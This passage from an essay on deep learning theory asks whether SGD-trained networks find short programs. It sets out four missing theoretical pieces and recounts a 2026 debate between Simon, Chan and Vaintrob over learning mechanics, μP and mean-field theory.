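Both theorems assume that someone has already found the minimiser. Wei and colleagues describe the loss in their proof as computationally intractable to minimise, and Chatterjee and Sudijono offer no way to find the minimiser except brute force. The parity of ten hidden bits among 100 has a 36-gate circuit, so the circuit theorem covers it, but if the conjectured lower bound holds, gradient training would need about 10^18 steps to learn it.

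### Four missing pieces

A theory that supported the program-search claim would need four things that nobody has yet supplied.

A theory of generalisation would need a definition of "program" for a network with continuous weights. Chatterjee and Sudijono can count repeated layers because the copies are exactly equal, which never happens after SGD. A good definition would ignore changes that don't affect the computation, such as rescaling relu neurons, but would distinguish a loop from a table that gives the same answers. The automata that van Rossem and Saxe extracted from recurrent networks come close to this. For networks in general, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists formally defining features, circuits and mechanisms among ten open directions. Researchers in singular learning theory hope to derive such structure from the geometry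 of the loss.

A theory must also prove that training favours smaller programs. Simon and colleagues ask whether deep learning minimises some notion of complexity, and name Kolmogorov complexity, circuit size and weight norm as candidates. The norm alone is a poor guide to generalisation. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed handwritten digits for a kernel method, the norm of the solution rose from 220 to 390 while the test error halved. Bushnaq's conjectures, Jacot's penalty R and Vaintrob and Hänni's mean-field theorem are all attempts to capture a preference for smaller programs, but the mean-field theorem is still too coarse to favour a circuit of 1,000 gates over one of a million.

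The next step is to prove that SGD follows the preference when the target belongs to some natural class. The class has to exclude large hidden parities and pseudorandom functions, or the theorem would be false. The theorem should cover targets whose parts each lower the error, as in staircases and in Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's trees of gates, without assuming that the network is given the right wiring in advance. It also has to be consistent with the random-label experiment, in which SGD quickly stores a table.

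Much current work looks for models of training that can be solved exactly. A main example is deep linear networks, which have many layers but no non-linear functions. They can compute only linear functions, so they contain no circuits worth finding. The first item on Simon and colleagues' list is solvable models that are non-linear in both the weights and the data.

Finally, the theory would have to identify what property of photographs and text allows efficient predictors to exist and SGD to find them. Candidates include the hierarchical structure of images and sentences, and power laws such as Zipf's law for word frequencies. Cagnetta and colleagues made progress on this by deriving scaling exponents from the statistics of text, but their derivation doesn't involve programs. Lauren Greenspan describes a research programme with one team on learning theory, led by Vaintrob, one on interpretability,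 and one that builds artificial data sets with a known structure, so that researchers can check whether a network has found it.

### Is such a theory likely?

In April 2026, researchers debated the prospects of deep learning theory. Simon and colleagues, including Jacot, predicted a theory they call learning mechanics. It would describe training through averages over many weights and examples, much as the physics of gases describes pressure without following each molecule.

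One example is the edge of stability. When a network trains on all its data at once with step size η, the largest curvature of the loss tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then stay there. On a simple bowl of curvature s, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs, so the steps overshoot by more and more once s exceeds 2/η. Another example is μP, a rule for scaling the weights and step sizes of wide networks. With it, engineers can tune the step size on a small model and use it on a large one.

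Laws like these can be right without revealing anything about programs. Lawrence Chan made a similar complaint in *Quick Paper Review* (2026). He thought Simon and colleagues argued more convincingly that some theory would exist than that it would be useful or broad, and he wasn't convinced by the claim in their title. Learning mechanics isn't meant to identify the algorithm in any particular network, and he saw almost no practical results apart from rules such as μP. In *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), he presented the random-label experiment as the end of an earlier period of optimism, and he gave Nagarajan and Kolter's paper a similar role in *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*.

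A commenter on the review suggested that if a sophisticated theory of learning explains so little about language models, most of what needs explaining may lie in the data. Chan replied that the learner must matter too, since a rock can't generalise from any amount of data. That seems right, and the experiments on parity with fair and biased bits support both points, because changing either the inputs or the training method can determine whether a network learns parity.

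Vaintrob defended theory by comparing it to physics in the 1930s, when someone who wanted to know the fate of the sun would have had only partial tools. It would have been a mistake, Vaintrob argued, to dismiss those tools because none explained the whole sun. Chan answered that physicists of that time already knew what the sun was made of and how it produced energy. In his view, deep learning theory has regularities such as scaling laws, but only a very rudimentary account of how SGD produces capable systems.

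Vaintrob's main evidence came from mean-field theory. *Mean field sequence*, an introduction to his team's approach, uses the term loosely for methods from the physics of many interacting particles. He cited his theorem with Hänni on Bayesian learning, and added that mean-field theory reproduces the algorithm networks learn for modular addition, while the kernel theory of wide networks doesn't.

Within days, after talking to Vaintrob and Hänni and reading more of the literature, Chan wrote that he had perhaps been too harsh. He had thought of μP as the work of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but now saw that it grew out of a tradition of studying how signals pass through wide random networks, which had made predictions and confirmed them. He still thought that a theory of why SGD generalises was far from established, and that mean-field work didn't address the puzzles raised by the random-label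 experiment and by Nagarajan and Kolter.

That last judgement is fair for the studies of signals and training, but too strong for the Bayesian theorem. The number of examples in that theorem depends on the target, not the network's width, so its result can differ between true and random labels. However, the theorem has no connection to SGD.

Simon and colleagues also considered the objection that AI will work out a theory of deep learning before people do. They thought it unlikely that AI working alone would suddenly solve the problem, and expected human experts to stay involved. Since then, AI systems have settled many open questions in complexity theory, which weakens this answer for questions already stated precisely, such as whether SGD learns every staircase of parities in the conjectured number of steps. The question of whether SGD finds short programs will not be precise until someone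 defines what counts as a program in a network's weights.
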